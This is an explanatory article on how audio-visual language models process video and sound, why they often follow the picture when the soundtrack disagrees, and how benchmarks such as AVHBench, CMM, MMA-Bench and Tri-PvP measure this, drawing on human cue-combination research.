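# How multimodal language models handle conflicting sound and video

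## How does a language model take in video and sound, and what should it do when they disagree?

An audio-visual language model takes in video, sound and text, and answers in text. Developers use such models in areas such as video analysis, education, robotics and health care. The picture and the sound match in most recordings, but not all. Suppose a clip shows a police car at the kerb with its siren off, while the soundtrack contains only two people talking. If a user asks, "What do you hear?", the correct answer is speech. A model that answers "a siren" has used the picture to answer a question about the sound.

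The police car example is invented, but real models make similar errors. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, gave Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a clip of a helicopter over a city. The soundtrack had a crying baby and a child talking, but no helicopter noise. Told to describe the sound, the model reported a "clear and distinct" helicopter, with a child's voice and some music in the background. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *AVHBench*, call this error video-driven audio hallucination, in which the model reports a sound that is not in the recording because the picture suggests it. They also test for the reverse error, in which a sound leads the model to report an object that is not in view.

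### From frames and sound to one sequence

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, each of which is a vector (a list of numbers). For text, the model looks up a vector for each word or piece of a word. Video and sound need more preparation, and most audio-visual models prepare them roughly as Selvakumar and colleagues describe.

A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on images, cuts each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. An audio encoder does much the same with a spectrogram, a chart of the sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. These vectors are of little direct use to the language model because each encoder learned its own way of representing things, so smaller networks called adapters map them into the space the language model uses for words. In VideoLLaMA2, an open model used in many of the experiments in this field, every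 vector in that space has 3,584 numbers. An image patch showing part of a police car, a fraction of a second of speech and the word "hear" are then all vectors of the same length, so they can go in one sequence with the user's question.

The order of that sequence varies. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) built two arrangements on VideoLLaMA2. One puts all the sound tokens in a block after the picture tokens, so the model has to work out which sound goes with which frame. The other interleaves them, so that each of 16 frames sits next to its sound token, and both carry an extra vector marking their time in the video. Interleaving should make it easier for the model to compare the channels (a channel, or modality, is one kind of input, here video, sound or text), but it doesn't force the model to do so. Sudheer and colleagues saw no gain in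 accuracy from it.

### Layers and attention

The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. Attention combines information from only that token and the ones before it, and then a small network processes each token separately. The layer adds the result of each step to the existing vector, so information builds up from layer to layer. The question usually comes after the picture and sound, so its tokens and those of the answer can draw on all of both.

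How much they draw on each is a matter of attention weights. To update a token, the layer first computes a score for every token it may draw on, by comparing two vectors: a "query" from the token under update and a "key" from the other one. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, $a_j$ is its weight, and the sum runs over all the tokens the layer can use. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the layer blends information from the tokens in those proportions. The weights always add up to one, so more weight on the picture means less for everything else. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned way of scoring.

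Researchers describe the balance between channels with two quantities that are easy to confuse. A channel's attention share is the fraction of the total attention weight that its tokens receive together. Its per-token attention is that share divided by the number of its tokens. Suppose a clip has 900 video tokens that get a weight of 0.0005 each and 100 sound tokens that get 0.001 each. Video has the larger attention share, 0.45 against 0.10, but each sound token gets twice the weight of a video token. One could therefore call the model visual or auditory, depending on which quantity one uses. Neither quantity is enough to establish what caused the answer, because a token can receive a lot of weight without changing the output. Selvakumar and colleagues therefore also block the connections from one channel and check whether the answer changes.

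After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and another softmax converts those scores into probabilities for the next word. Nothing in this procedure checks the chosen word against the soundtrack. A high probability for "siren" can come from the sound tokens, the picture tokens, or text about police cars in the training data, and the user sees the same word in each case.

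### Conflict, bias and shortcuts

Sudheer and colleagues count a clip as a conflict only if each stream makes sense alone but the two cannot belong to the same event, as when a video of a barking dog comes with the sound of a revving engine. The police car clip does not quite meet this definition, because two people could be talking near a parked police car. Both clips count under a wider definition, in which a cue conflict is an input whose channels support different answers to the same question. Whether there is a conflict then depends on the question as well as the clip. The police car clip has one if the question is "What do you hear?", because the picture suggests a siren, but not if the question is "What colour is the car?"

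Modality bias is a model's systematic tendency to follow one channel when channels disagree. A single wrong answer isn't enough to show it, because that could be an accident. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier measurements could mistake a different preference for modality bias. An image can show a dog or the written words "this is a dog", and a recording can contain barking or a voice saying those words. If a test always uses photographs for the image and speech for the sound, a model that favours direct evidence over statements will appear to favour sight over hearing.

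Bias in this sense describes a model's behaviour, which may or may not be a fault. Over-reliance is a fault, and means following a channel more than the question or the quality of the evidence justifies. Showing that a model over-relies on a channel therefore requires a standard for how much it should have followed that channel. The standard depends partly on the question, so the same model can be right to follow the sound in a clip when asked one question and wrong to follow it when asked another.

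Over-reliance can come from a shortcut, a way of reaching the answer that works on ordinary data but skips the evidence the question is about. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the people around it. In ordinary videos, barking dogs come with barks and falling objects with thuds, so a model that recognises the event can guess the sound, and neither its training nor the usual tests will penalise the guess.

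Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) tested such guessing in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*. They replaced the soundtracks of ordinary clips with silence and still asked models to pick the class that best described the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model now several generations old, picked the class of the missing sound 59.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues reasonably call the task ill-posed, since there was no sound to classify. The figure doesn't measure what the model does when real sounds contradict the picture, but it makes a good score on ordinary clips weak evidence that a model has used the soundtrack at all.

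### Three kinds of right answer

Some questions are about only the sound or only the picture. "What do you hear?", for example, is about the soundtrack, however clear the picture is. Chen and colleagues built their test set, MMA-Bench, around such questions. For instance, they take a video of a church bell, put a dog's barking on the soundtrack, and ask separately which class best describes the visual content and which best describes the sound. The right answers are "church bell" and "dog". A model that always follows the picture, or always follows the sound, gets only one of the two right. The picture may still help a model identify a faint or muffled noise, as it helps people, but seeing an object does not show that its sound is on the soundtrack.

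Other questions are about a hidden fact that neither channel contains, such as how a woman feels when she smiles at the camera and says in a flat voice that everything is fine. Her face and voice are both evidence of her feeling, and the right answer is the one the stronger evidence supports. If, for people in her situation, a smile like hers is twice as likely from someone happy as from someone sad, and a voice like hers is eight times as likely from someone sad as from someone happy, then the odds are four to one that she is sad. This assumes that happiness and sadness were equally likely to begin with, and that face and voice are independent signs of the feeling. If the recording of her voice were less clear, or she were worse at hiding her feelings, her face could easily be the stronger evidence. So a model that follows faces on such questions has a modality bias but has not necessarily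 made a mistake. Showing that it was mistaken would require knowing how the woman actually felt from a source other than the clip.

In other cases, nothing in the input favours any channel. In Tri-PvP, a test set by Piao and colleagues, an image, a recording and a line of text conflict, for example by each indicating a different animal, and the question does not mention seeing, hearing or reading. The designers balanced the labels so that no channel is more trustworthy than another. Picking one would be arbitrary, so the appropriate response is to report the conflict. Piao and colleagues accept an answer that states that the sources disagree, or one that lists what each source contains without choosing between them. They do not offer this as a rule for every situation, and note that in practice the proper weighting may depend on the quality of the signals, the reliability of the sources and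 the task.

These questions also require different things of the model. Sudheer and colleagues list four steps for judging a conflict: extract evidence from the sound, extract evidence from the video, bind the two together, and decide whether they describe the same event. To answer "What do you hear?", the model only has to extract evidence from the sound and leave the video out of its answer. To report a conflict, it has to complete all four steps. A model could do well at either task and badly at the other, so a score on one shouldn't be treated as a score on both.

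### When favouring one channel is correct

Psychologists worked on the hidden-fact problem long before language models existed, and they have a precise rule for the simplest version of it. Take a quantity such as the position of an event. Sight gives an estimate $\hat{S}_V$ and hearing an estimate $\hat{S}_A$. Each is right on average but has random error, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$, and the errors are independent. Combine them as $w_V\hat{S}_V + w_A\hat{S}_A$, with weights that add up to one. The variance of the result is $w_V^2\sigma_V^2 + w_A^2\sigma_A^2$, and it is smallest when

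$$w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_A^2}, \qquad w_A = \frac{1/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_A^2}.$$

In words, each cue's weight is its inverse variance divided by the sum of the inverse variances.

Suppose a ball hits a screen, and an observer's typical error (the standard deviation) in locating the impact is 1 degree by sight and 3 degrees by hearing. The variances are 1 and 9, the inverse variances are 1 and 1/9, and the weights are 0.9 for sight and 0.1 for hearing. If the picture puts the impact at 0 degrees and the sound puts it at 10, the best estimate is 1 degree. If blurring the video raises the visual error to 6 degrees, the inverse variances become 1/36 and 1/9, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the best estimate moves to 8 degrees. In both cases, adding the weaker cue reduces the error below that of the better cue alone, from 1 degree to about 0.95 in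 the first case and from 3 degrees to about 2.7 in the second.

People come close to this rule in the laboratory. Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, asked observers to judge the height of a ridge that they could see and touch. They first measured how precise each sense was alone, with four levels of noise in the image. Then they made the seen and felt heights differ slightly and recorded which one the judgements favoured. With a clean image, the smallest difference people could reliably detect (the threshold) was 0.04 of the ridge's height by sight and roughly 0.085 by touch. Under the rule, vision should then get a weight of about 0.8. At the highest noise level the visual threshold rose to 0.2, and the predicted weight falls to about 0.15. The observers' judgements shifted from sight to touch much as predicted.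 The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted within the one second that each ridge was present.

The classic case for sight and sound is ventriloquism, where a voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, had people locate brief blobs of light and clicks. Errors were around 6 degrees for the clicks, and ranged from about 1 degree for the smallest blobs to about 20 for the most blurred. When a blob and a click came from slightly different places, people perceived the source as closer to the light if the blob was small and closer to the click if it was very large. For blobs in between, they reported a position near the average. The rule predicted these shifts from the single-sense measurements alone, with no adjustable parameters. However, in an earlier experiment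 by Battaglia and colleagues, vision dominated more than the rule predicts, and Alais and Burr cannot say for certain why the results differ.

A strong preference for the picture is not in itself an error, since a good observer who could see clearly but hear poorly would show the same preference. Unlike an over-reliant observer, though, a good one would rely less on the picture as it got worse. This suggests that degrading the video and checking whether a model's answers move towards the sound is more informative than counting how often the model sides with the video.

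The rule has two limits that matter when applying it to language models. First, it works only for quantities that can be averaged, and a siren and a conversation can't be. When the answers are categories, the nearest equivalent is to multiply odds, as with the smiling woman. Second, the rule is for estimating a hidden fact, so it doesn't cover questions about one channel, and people are not a perfect model for answering those. In *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, McGurk and MacDonald (1976) dubbed the syllable "ba" onto film of a woman whose lips were forming "ga". Adults reported hearing "da", which was in neither channel, though they reported "ba" correctly with the soundtrack alone. "Da" is wrong as an account of what was on the tape, although combining sound with lip movements usually serves listeners well in conversation.

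The more serious limit is that the rule assumes both cues come from the same source. The experiments had that assumption built in. Alais and Burr told their observers to imagine each flash and click as a single event, like a ball hitting the screen. Ernst and Banks never let the seen and felt heights differ by more than 11%. They expected that people might discount one of the senses if the gap were larger.

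Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, tested what happens when the gap between sight and sound grows. Nineteen people saw a flash and heard a tone, each at one of five positions, and reported both positions separately. The flash pulled the tone's perceived position towards it when they were close together, but its influence weakened as the distance grew. The weighting rule doesn't predict this. People's error was about 2 degrees for vision and about 9 for hearing, so the rule would give vision around 95% of the weight, and the tone should have seemed to come from almost exactly where the flash was. A model that always merges the cues explained 56% of the variance in the responses, compared with 97% for a model that first estimates how probable it is that the flash and tone have a common source.

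That probability, $p$, determines how far the weighting rule applies. In simplified form, the estimate of where the sound came from is $p$ times the merged estimate plus $(1-p)$ times the estimate from hearing alone. In the earlier example of the ball on the screen with the sharp picture, the merged estimate was 1 degree and the estimate from sound alone was 10 degrees. The final estimate is therefore 1 degree if a common source is certain ($p=1$), 5.5 degrees if common and separate sources are equally likely ($p=0.5$), and 10 degrees, however precise the picture, if the sources are certainly separate ($p=0$).

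In a swapped clip, a test video whose soundtrack comes from another video, the picture and sound have separate sources by construction. A model has to infer this from how badly they fit. Ordinary training videos presumably train it to treat what is on screen as the source of the sound, which is mostly correct for those videos. Körding and colleagues' participants began with a much weaker expectation, behaving on average as if the chance of a common source was 0.28. A model that starts with a probability near 1 for a common source will tend to merge the church bell with the barking, and a sharper picture of the bell will make the merger worse.

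## How do researchers test which channel a model trusts?

A model can guess the sounds of an ordinary clip from its picture, so even a large test on such clips can't show which channel the model used. Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) point out in *Don't Let the Video Speak* that sight and sound are strongly correlated in the large datasets that developers train on, which gives models plenty of opportunity to learn this shortcut. Selvakumar and colleagues call instead for tests on inputs whose sound and picture don't match. Researchers get such inputs by editing or selecting clips, and their choice of method limits what they can conclude.

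### Ways of separating sight from sound

The most direct edit is to swap the soundtrack, as in the clip of a church bell paired with the sound of a dog barking. If a model reports hearing a bell, that answer can't have come from the soundtrack. But the swap doesn't show why the model followed the picture. It may have recognised the barking and ignored it, or failed to recognise it and relied on the picture instead.

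Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, ask a model a yes/no question about one channel, then replace that channel so that the right answer changes and ask again. The model passes the pair only if both answers are right. Three open models passed 59.7% of these pairs on average when they received only the channel they needed, but 44.0% when they received both. Replacing the other channel, which should make no difference, changed 17.0% of their answers.

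Researchers can mute a visible object without replacing its sound. In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) silence one instrument in videos of several playing, then ask the model whether that instrument's sound is present. A model may answer "yes" because it relies on the picture, but also because the question mentions the instrument, because it tends to say "yes" in general, or because it struggles to pick one instrument out of an ensemble. Unedited recordings can also work, since many visible objects make no noise. In *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone planning a woodworking project with a hammer in sight, while the soundtrack has only speech and birdsong.

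Researchers can blank the frames or remove the video to measure what the model can get from the sound alone. Comparing this with the full clip shows the effect of adding the picture. Because removing the picture also removes the conflict, this test can't show which channel would win one. Results from removing a channel may also depend on details of the set-up. Kim and colleagues found that the open model VideoLLaMA2 answered 80.7% of a set of questions about the picture correctly when given video without sound, and 75.2% with the sound included. Baid and colleagues, apparently using the same model and task, found the opposite, with 61.5% correct without sound and 77.2% with it. Different versions of the model or different ways of removing the sound might explain this. Until the cause is known, neither result is good evidence about how sound affects answers about the picture.

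A gentler approach is to degrade one channel in steps, as the experiments on human cue combination did. Leng and colleagues blurred the woodworking video and found that as the blur increased, the model became less likely to answer a question about hammering with a wrong "yes" and more likely to answer with a correct "no". On another clip, of shoes worn on fingers, blur made the model more likely to report shoes on feet, so blur doesn't simply make it say "no" more often. Because each result comes from a single clip, they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of a general pattern.

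Researchers can test which channel a model trusts without a right answer by giving each channel its own label. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) combine an image, a recording and a sentence from three different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. They then ask the model, "Which option best describes what this example is mainly about?" The three options, one for each channel, appear in random order, so the model's choice shows which channel it followed. The choice doesn't show that the model made a mistake. The comparison is also uneven, because the sentence states its content outright while the model has to recognise the image and the sound. Piao and colleagues built Tri-PvP to remove this confound.

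### Three benchmarks

AVHBench, by Kim and colleagues, has 2,136 videos, 1,106 real and 1,030 with swapped soundtracks. It has 5,302 yes/no questions about them, half with the answer "yes". Of all the questions, 2,290 are about sounds that the picture may suggest ("Is the dog making sound in the audio?"), 1,136 are about things in view that the sound may suggest, and 1,876 are about whether picture and sound match. In the questions about sounds, the object is always visible. It makes a noise on the "yes" items and is silent on the "no" items, so the picture misleads only on the "no" items and may help on the others.

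Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 and an image-tagging model to sort the contents of each clip into seen, heard or both. Human annotators then checked the results and corrected about 20% of the answers. The clips last about ten seconds, and the test focuses on environmental sounds rather than speech. Most of the first six models tested scored near or below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. In a later round, Gemini Flash scored 83.3% on questions about the picture but only 63.0% on questions about the sound.

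Leng and colleagues' CMM benchmark has 1,200 clips in six groups of 200. Each clip has two questions, one about something present and one about something absent. Three groups test over-reliance on vision, sound or language, and the other three test for errors caused by learned associations, such as reporting trees after hearing birds. In the vision group, the questions are about sounds, as in the hammer example. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly said a sound was absent in 36.5% of cases in that group, and correctly said an object was absent in 86.5% of cases in the sound group.

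Ye and colleagues' AV-ConfuseBench is much smaller. Its muted part has 73 questions about 39 videos, and the correct answer is always "no". Models even learn from the prompt that some instrument is muted. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 7 of the 73 correctly (9.6%), Gemini 2.5 Flash 21 (28.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 (68.5%). With so few questions, the last figure has a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. In the other part, which combines 20 videos with five unrelated sounds, such as thunder or an electric drill, models describe what they see and hear. Another language model scores each description from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.66 for the picture and 2.83 for the sound, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 4.32 and 1.02.

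The newest scores on the two larger benchmarks are from November 2026. *PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models as a baseline for a correction method. The table gives the models' accuracy without correction.

| Model | AVHBench: questions about sound | AVHBench: questions about the picture | CMM: over-reliance on vision | CMM: over-reliance on sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 70.8% | 76.1% | 72.3% | 82.3% |
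| OmniVinci | 72.2% | 68.8% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 73.4% | 80.5% | 70.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 73.0% | 80.4% | 66.5% | 70.3% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the models do worse when the picture is misleading than when the sound is. The exception is OmniVinci on AVHBench. The gap in those seven ranges from about 3 to 15 points, depending on the model and the test. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

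### Turning answers into a measure

One simple measure is how much a model's accuracy falls from matched to conflicting clips. Baid and colleagues measured a similar fall for written descriptions, using 400 matched clips and 400 versions with a different but plausible soundtrack. They scored VideoLLaMA2's descriptions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a text matches a reference description. After the swap, the score for descriptions of the sound fell from 27.9 to 13.1, while the score for descriptions of the picture changed little, from 28.5 to 29.7.

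The drop in accuracy from matched to swapped clips can combine two effects, because the model loses the help of a matching picture and the conflicting picture may also mislead it. Suppose a model identifies 60% of sounds from the soundtrack alone, 90% on matched clips and 40% on swapped ones. Losing the matching picture accounts for 30 points of the 50-point drop, and the conflicting picture accounts for the other 20. A second model that scores 90% on matched clips and 40% on the soundtrack alone could show the same drop without the conflict doing any harm. Researchers therefore need the sound-only score to separate the two effects.

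Yan and colleagues' measure, the modality selection rate, is the share of conflict items on which the model picks a given channel's label:

$$\text{MSR}_m = \frac{n_m}{N}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of items on which the model chose the label of channel $m$, and $N$ is the total number of conflict items. Chance is one divided by the number of channels, so 33.3% with three channels and 50% with two. On 1,000 items with three channels, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 72% for the image, far above chance, and 7% for the text, far below it. A rate of one third for every channel could come from a model that balances the channels or from one that chooses at random.

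For yes/no tests, Leng and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two kinds of item:

$$\text{PA} = \frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{all "yes" items}}, \qquad \text{HR} = \frac{\text{correct "no" answers}}{\text{all "no" items}}$$

Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" items a model gets right, and hallucination resistance (HR) is the share of "no" items it gets right. On CMM's over-reliance-on-vision items, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 95.0% for PA and 56.5% for HR, according to earlier work quoted by Baid and colleagues. The average of 75.8% is respectable, but readers need the separate HR score to see that the model reported hearing 87 of the 200 absent sounds.

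The F1 score, which many papers also report, hides this even more. It combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of questions with a correct answer of "yes" that the model gets right, and it ignores correct "no" answers. Qwen2.5-Omni's result gives an F1 score of about 80%. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get 67% on a balanced test.

### Other explanations for the same scores

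A model that can't identify a sound may rely on the picture instead, which will look like a preference for sight. To detect this, researchers can test each channel alone. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides 10,138 items for such tests, each in six versions that present the same content through different combinations of text, picture and sound. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, did substantially worse when the content was presented as audio than as text. Yan and colleagues took their conflict items from *XModBench*, so part of the low selection rate for sound could reflect poor audio recognition.

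Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, retested models on questions they had got wrong with both channels, this time withholding the misleading one. The models now got 52.9% to 74.4% of them right on CMM and 31.9% to 46.2% on AVHBench. This suggests that some of the errors were not failures of perception, but a model that answered yes/no questions at random the second time would also correct half its errors. Retesting only the wrong answers also misses any right answers that are lost when a channel is removed. Kim and colleagues' figures for VideoLLaMA2 imply that removing the picture raised its accuracy on AVHBench from about 62% to 83% for absent sounds but lowered it from about 87% to 76% for sounds that were present, an overall gain of less than 6 points.

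The most obvious danger in yes/no tests is a habit of answering "yes". Video-LLaMA, an older model, said "yes" to every AVHBench question about sound. AV-ConfuseBench's muted questions don't control for this habit, because accuracy on them is just the share of "no" answers. A balanced test with separate scores is much better, and Ra and colleagues' pairs are stricter still, since a model that always says "yes" passes none of them. It also helps to compare results on absent sounds and absent objects. A uniform "yes" habit can't explain Gemini 1.5 Flash's 36.5% on absent sounds, because the same habit would have hurt it on absent objects, where it got 86.5%.

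Even balanced scores don't fully separate a general habit of answering "yes" from the influence of the picture. In AVHBench's questions about sound, the object is visible in both "yes" and "no" items, so either one would raise the number of "yes" answers on both. Questions about sounds that neither channel suggests would be a useful control. If the model reliably answered "no" to those but still reported sounds from silent objects in view, the picture would be the more likely cause.

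The wording of the question also affects what is tested. AVHBench, CMM and MMA-Bench name a channel in the question to test whether a model can keep to it, while Yan and colleagues' test and Tri-PvP use neutral questions to test what it does without that guidance. Neutral wording is difficult because even a phrase like "mainly about" could favour the picture if the model treats sound as background. Any question about hammering also suggests hammering to the model, whatever the clip contains. Asking for a free description avoids that hint.

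Free descriptions also let a model mention both channels or report the conflict, which Yan and colleagues' three options don't allow. Fixed answers are easier to score, but only if the model keeps to the format. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model hadn't given a clear "yes" or "no" after five attempts. X-InstructBLIP, one of their first six models, scored 16.3% on questions about sound, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably largely because it failed to answer in the required form.

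Scoring free descriptions usually requires another model, which may mistakenly reward fluent text or treat a sound as correct because it fits the scene. Ye and colleagues' paper names GPT-4 as the judge in one place but cites a DeepSeek model in another. People should check a sample of both the scores and the reference answers. Baid and colleagues had a Gemini 2.5 model write their references, checked a random 10% by hand, and found 95% of those accurate. Errors at that rate could matter when two models differ by a few points, but hardly for a fall from 27.9 to 13.1.

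Results from swapped clips also may not apply to real recordings. Few real videos have thunder over an indoor concert, and a model might handle such a clip badly because it is strange, or well because the mismatch is so obvious. Baid and colleagues made the conflicts in their descriptions test less strange by choosing plausible substitutes. Real clips with silent objects or off-screen sounds, as in CMM and half of AVHBench's videos, need no editing, but their conflicts are milder and researchers have less control over them. Reporting results for real and swapped clips separately would show whether the editing itself affects performance.

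Scores for the same model vary between papers. On CMM's over-reliance-on-vision items, Sun and colleagues report 66.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Mi and colleagues 69.3% and Ra and colleagues 69.5%. All three are below the 75.8% that Baid and colleagues quote for a Qwen2.5-Omni of unstated size. Mi and colleagues' accuracy and F1 imply that the model scored about 96% on "yes" items and 43% on "no" items, so nearly all the difference from the quoted result is in the "no" items. The gap is larger on AVHBench's questions about sound, where Ye and colleagues report 59.7% for the 3B version and Sun and colleagues report 73.4%. Comparisons between models are therefore safest within one paper, where the prompts, video processing and scoring are the same.

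## When picture and sound show different events, which does the model follow?

For objects and everyday sounds, most models follow the picture. The evidence comes from MMA-Bench, which names a channel in each question, and from neutral tests by Yan and colleagues and by Piao and colleagues. The size of the effect varies greatly between models, and difficulty recognizing sounds accounts for some of it.

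### Questions about one channel

Chen and colleagues presented MMA-Bench at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They started from about 20,000 short YouTube clips with sound labels, then removed sounds that often have no visible source, such as alarms, and clips with several competing sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni checked the remaining clips, and two researchers then had to approve each one. This left 658 clips with matching sound and picture, covering 49 classes of sound. Each also has a swapped version, with a soundtrack from another class. The model being tested picks each answer from a list of classes, so random guessing would get only a few per cent right.

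| Model | Picture question, matched | Picture question, swapped | Sound question, matched | Sound question, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7% | 91.9% | 57.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9% | 94.1% | 59.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
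| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 18.5% |
| ChatBridge | 51.6% | 54.7% | 41.6% | 7.1% |
| PandaGPT | 28.8% | 29.8% | 13.1% | 1.2% |

After the swap, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 35 points on sound questions and less than 3 on picture questions. Qwen3-Omni, the successor to Qwen2.5-Omni, lost 43 and 9. In two other models, sound and picture interfered with each other about equally. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 21 points on sound and 18 on the picture, and VideoLLaMA2 lost slightly more on the picture than on the sound.

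The accuracy figures in the table don't measure how often a model followed the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40% of the sound questions wrong even on matched clips, where following the picture would have given the right answer. It got 75% wrong on swapped clips, but some of those errors presumably also had other causes, so it probably followed the picture less than 75% of the time.

### Silent clips

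In the silent-soundtrack test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the class of the missing sound 95.6% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 91.8%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, a table in the paper lists 54.4%, but the text lists 46.6%. The text also lists 59.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Both of the text's figures are identical to the models' scores on matched clips with the sound on, so the text probably repeats the wrong figures. If so, the 59.2% doesn't measure how often Flash-Lite guesses a missing sound.

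Adding the correct answer, "None of the above", to the list made little difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it for 1.1% of silent clips and Qwen3-Omni for 11.7%.

Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on questions about sound when the video had no sound (95.6%) than when it had the matching sound (60.4%). Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that visual expectations drive the answers. The gap also shows that the soundtrack has a large effect, since a model that ignored it would score the same either way. It is unclear why the matching sound makes the answers worse, but perhaps the recordings contain traces of other events, such as wind or voices, and the model sometimes picks those instead. Most models in *AVI-Bench* (2026) also improved on tasks that can be completed with one channel when the other channel was removed.

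### False captions

A false caption can lower a model's accuracy more than a swapped soundtrack. Chen and colleagues took clips whose picture and sound matched and put a false caption before the question, such as "Video_caption: Vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 37.8% on the picture and from 46.6% to 12.0% on the sound. Adding 10,000 random text tokens after the question instead lowered the scores only to 63.7% and 34.8%. The meaning of the caption therefore seems to matter more than the amount of extra text.

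The caption had little effect on stronger models when the question was about the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.9 points and Qwen3-Omni 0.6, compared with 16.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these models did substantially worse on sound questions. The questions were about what was in the picture or the sound, which a caption can't change. Some deference to the caption is still understandable, because a user who supplies one might reasonably expect the model to take it into account.

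### A free choice between image, sound and text

Yan and colleagues found that models usually don't follow the text when they can choose among image, sound and text, despite the strong influence of captions. Their 1,000 three-way conflicts use still images instead of video and cover six categories, with every combination of three categories appearing equally often. The text has an advantage because each sentence rewords an answer option ("bird squawking" becomes "the bird is squawking").

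Eight of the ten models nonetheless chose the image more than half the time, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest at 82%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and the open model Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text on 52% of items. Every model chose the sound on less than 21% of items, and most did so on 10% or less. Ming-Lite-Omni chose the sound on 1% and the image on about 47%, so it chose the text only slightly more often than the image.

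Yan and colleagues also tested the channels in pairs. All ten models favored the image over both the text and the sound, and the text over the sound. But a model's preference between two channels can change when a third is added. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni favored the image over the text in the paired test, yet chose the text more than half the time once sound was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have reversed its preference for text over sound. With all three channels, it chose the image 72% of the time and the text 7%, which leaves about 21% for the sound unless some answers were invalid.

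The difference from the caption results may come partly from the length of the answer lists. A model with weak recognition has trouble choosing among dozens of classes, so a caption that names one of them is a strong hint. With only three options, the model needs to recognise much less.

### Direct and stated evidence

The results of Yan and colleagues could partly reflect a preference for direct evidence over statements. Tri-PvP separates this from a preference for one channel. For Tri-PvP, Piao and colleagues created 2,000 sets of three conflicting labels, covering animals, emotions, environments and musical instruments. Each set has four versions, making 8,000 items in total, because the image is either a photograph or a written sentence on a white background, and the sound is either a natural recording or a synthetic voice reading a sentence. The text is always a statement, such as "A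 cat is involved here".

Piao and colleagues tested five models in four conditions each and let them answer in their own words. GPT-5.4 nano sorted the answers by the channel they matched, and the researchers agreed with 97.1% of its decisions in a sample of 800. Following the image was the most common behaviour in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and condition. Both exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni when the image showed written words. With a photograph and a natural sound, the other four models followed the image on 59% to 73% of items.

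Qwen3-Omni is one of those four, at 73%, although it leaned towards text in the earlier three-way test. The results could differ because Piao and colleagues used the "Thinking" version of the model, which reasons before it answers, while Yan and colleagues used the "Instruct" version. They could also differ because the text in the multiple-choice test matched an answer option almost word for word. Either way, a single label such as "visual" or "textual" doesn't describe this model well.

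The next table gives the share of answers that followed the sound alone. The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni are averages over all six input orders, and the others are for the standard order of image, sound and text.

| Model | Photograph, natural sound | Photograph, spoken statement | Written words, natural sound | Written words, spoken statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.9% | 25.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
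| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.2% | 7.8% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 4.8% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.2% | 2.0% | 17.2% | 1.1% |

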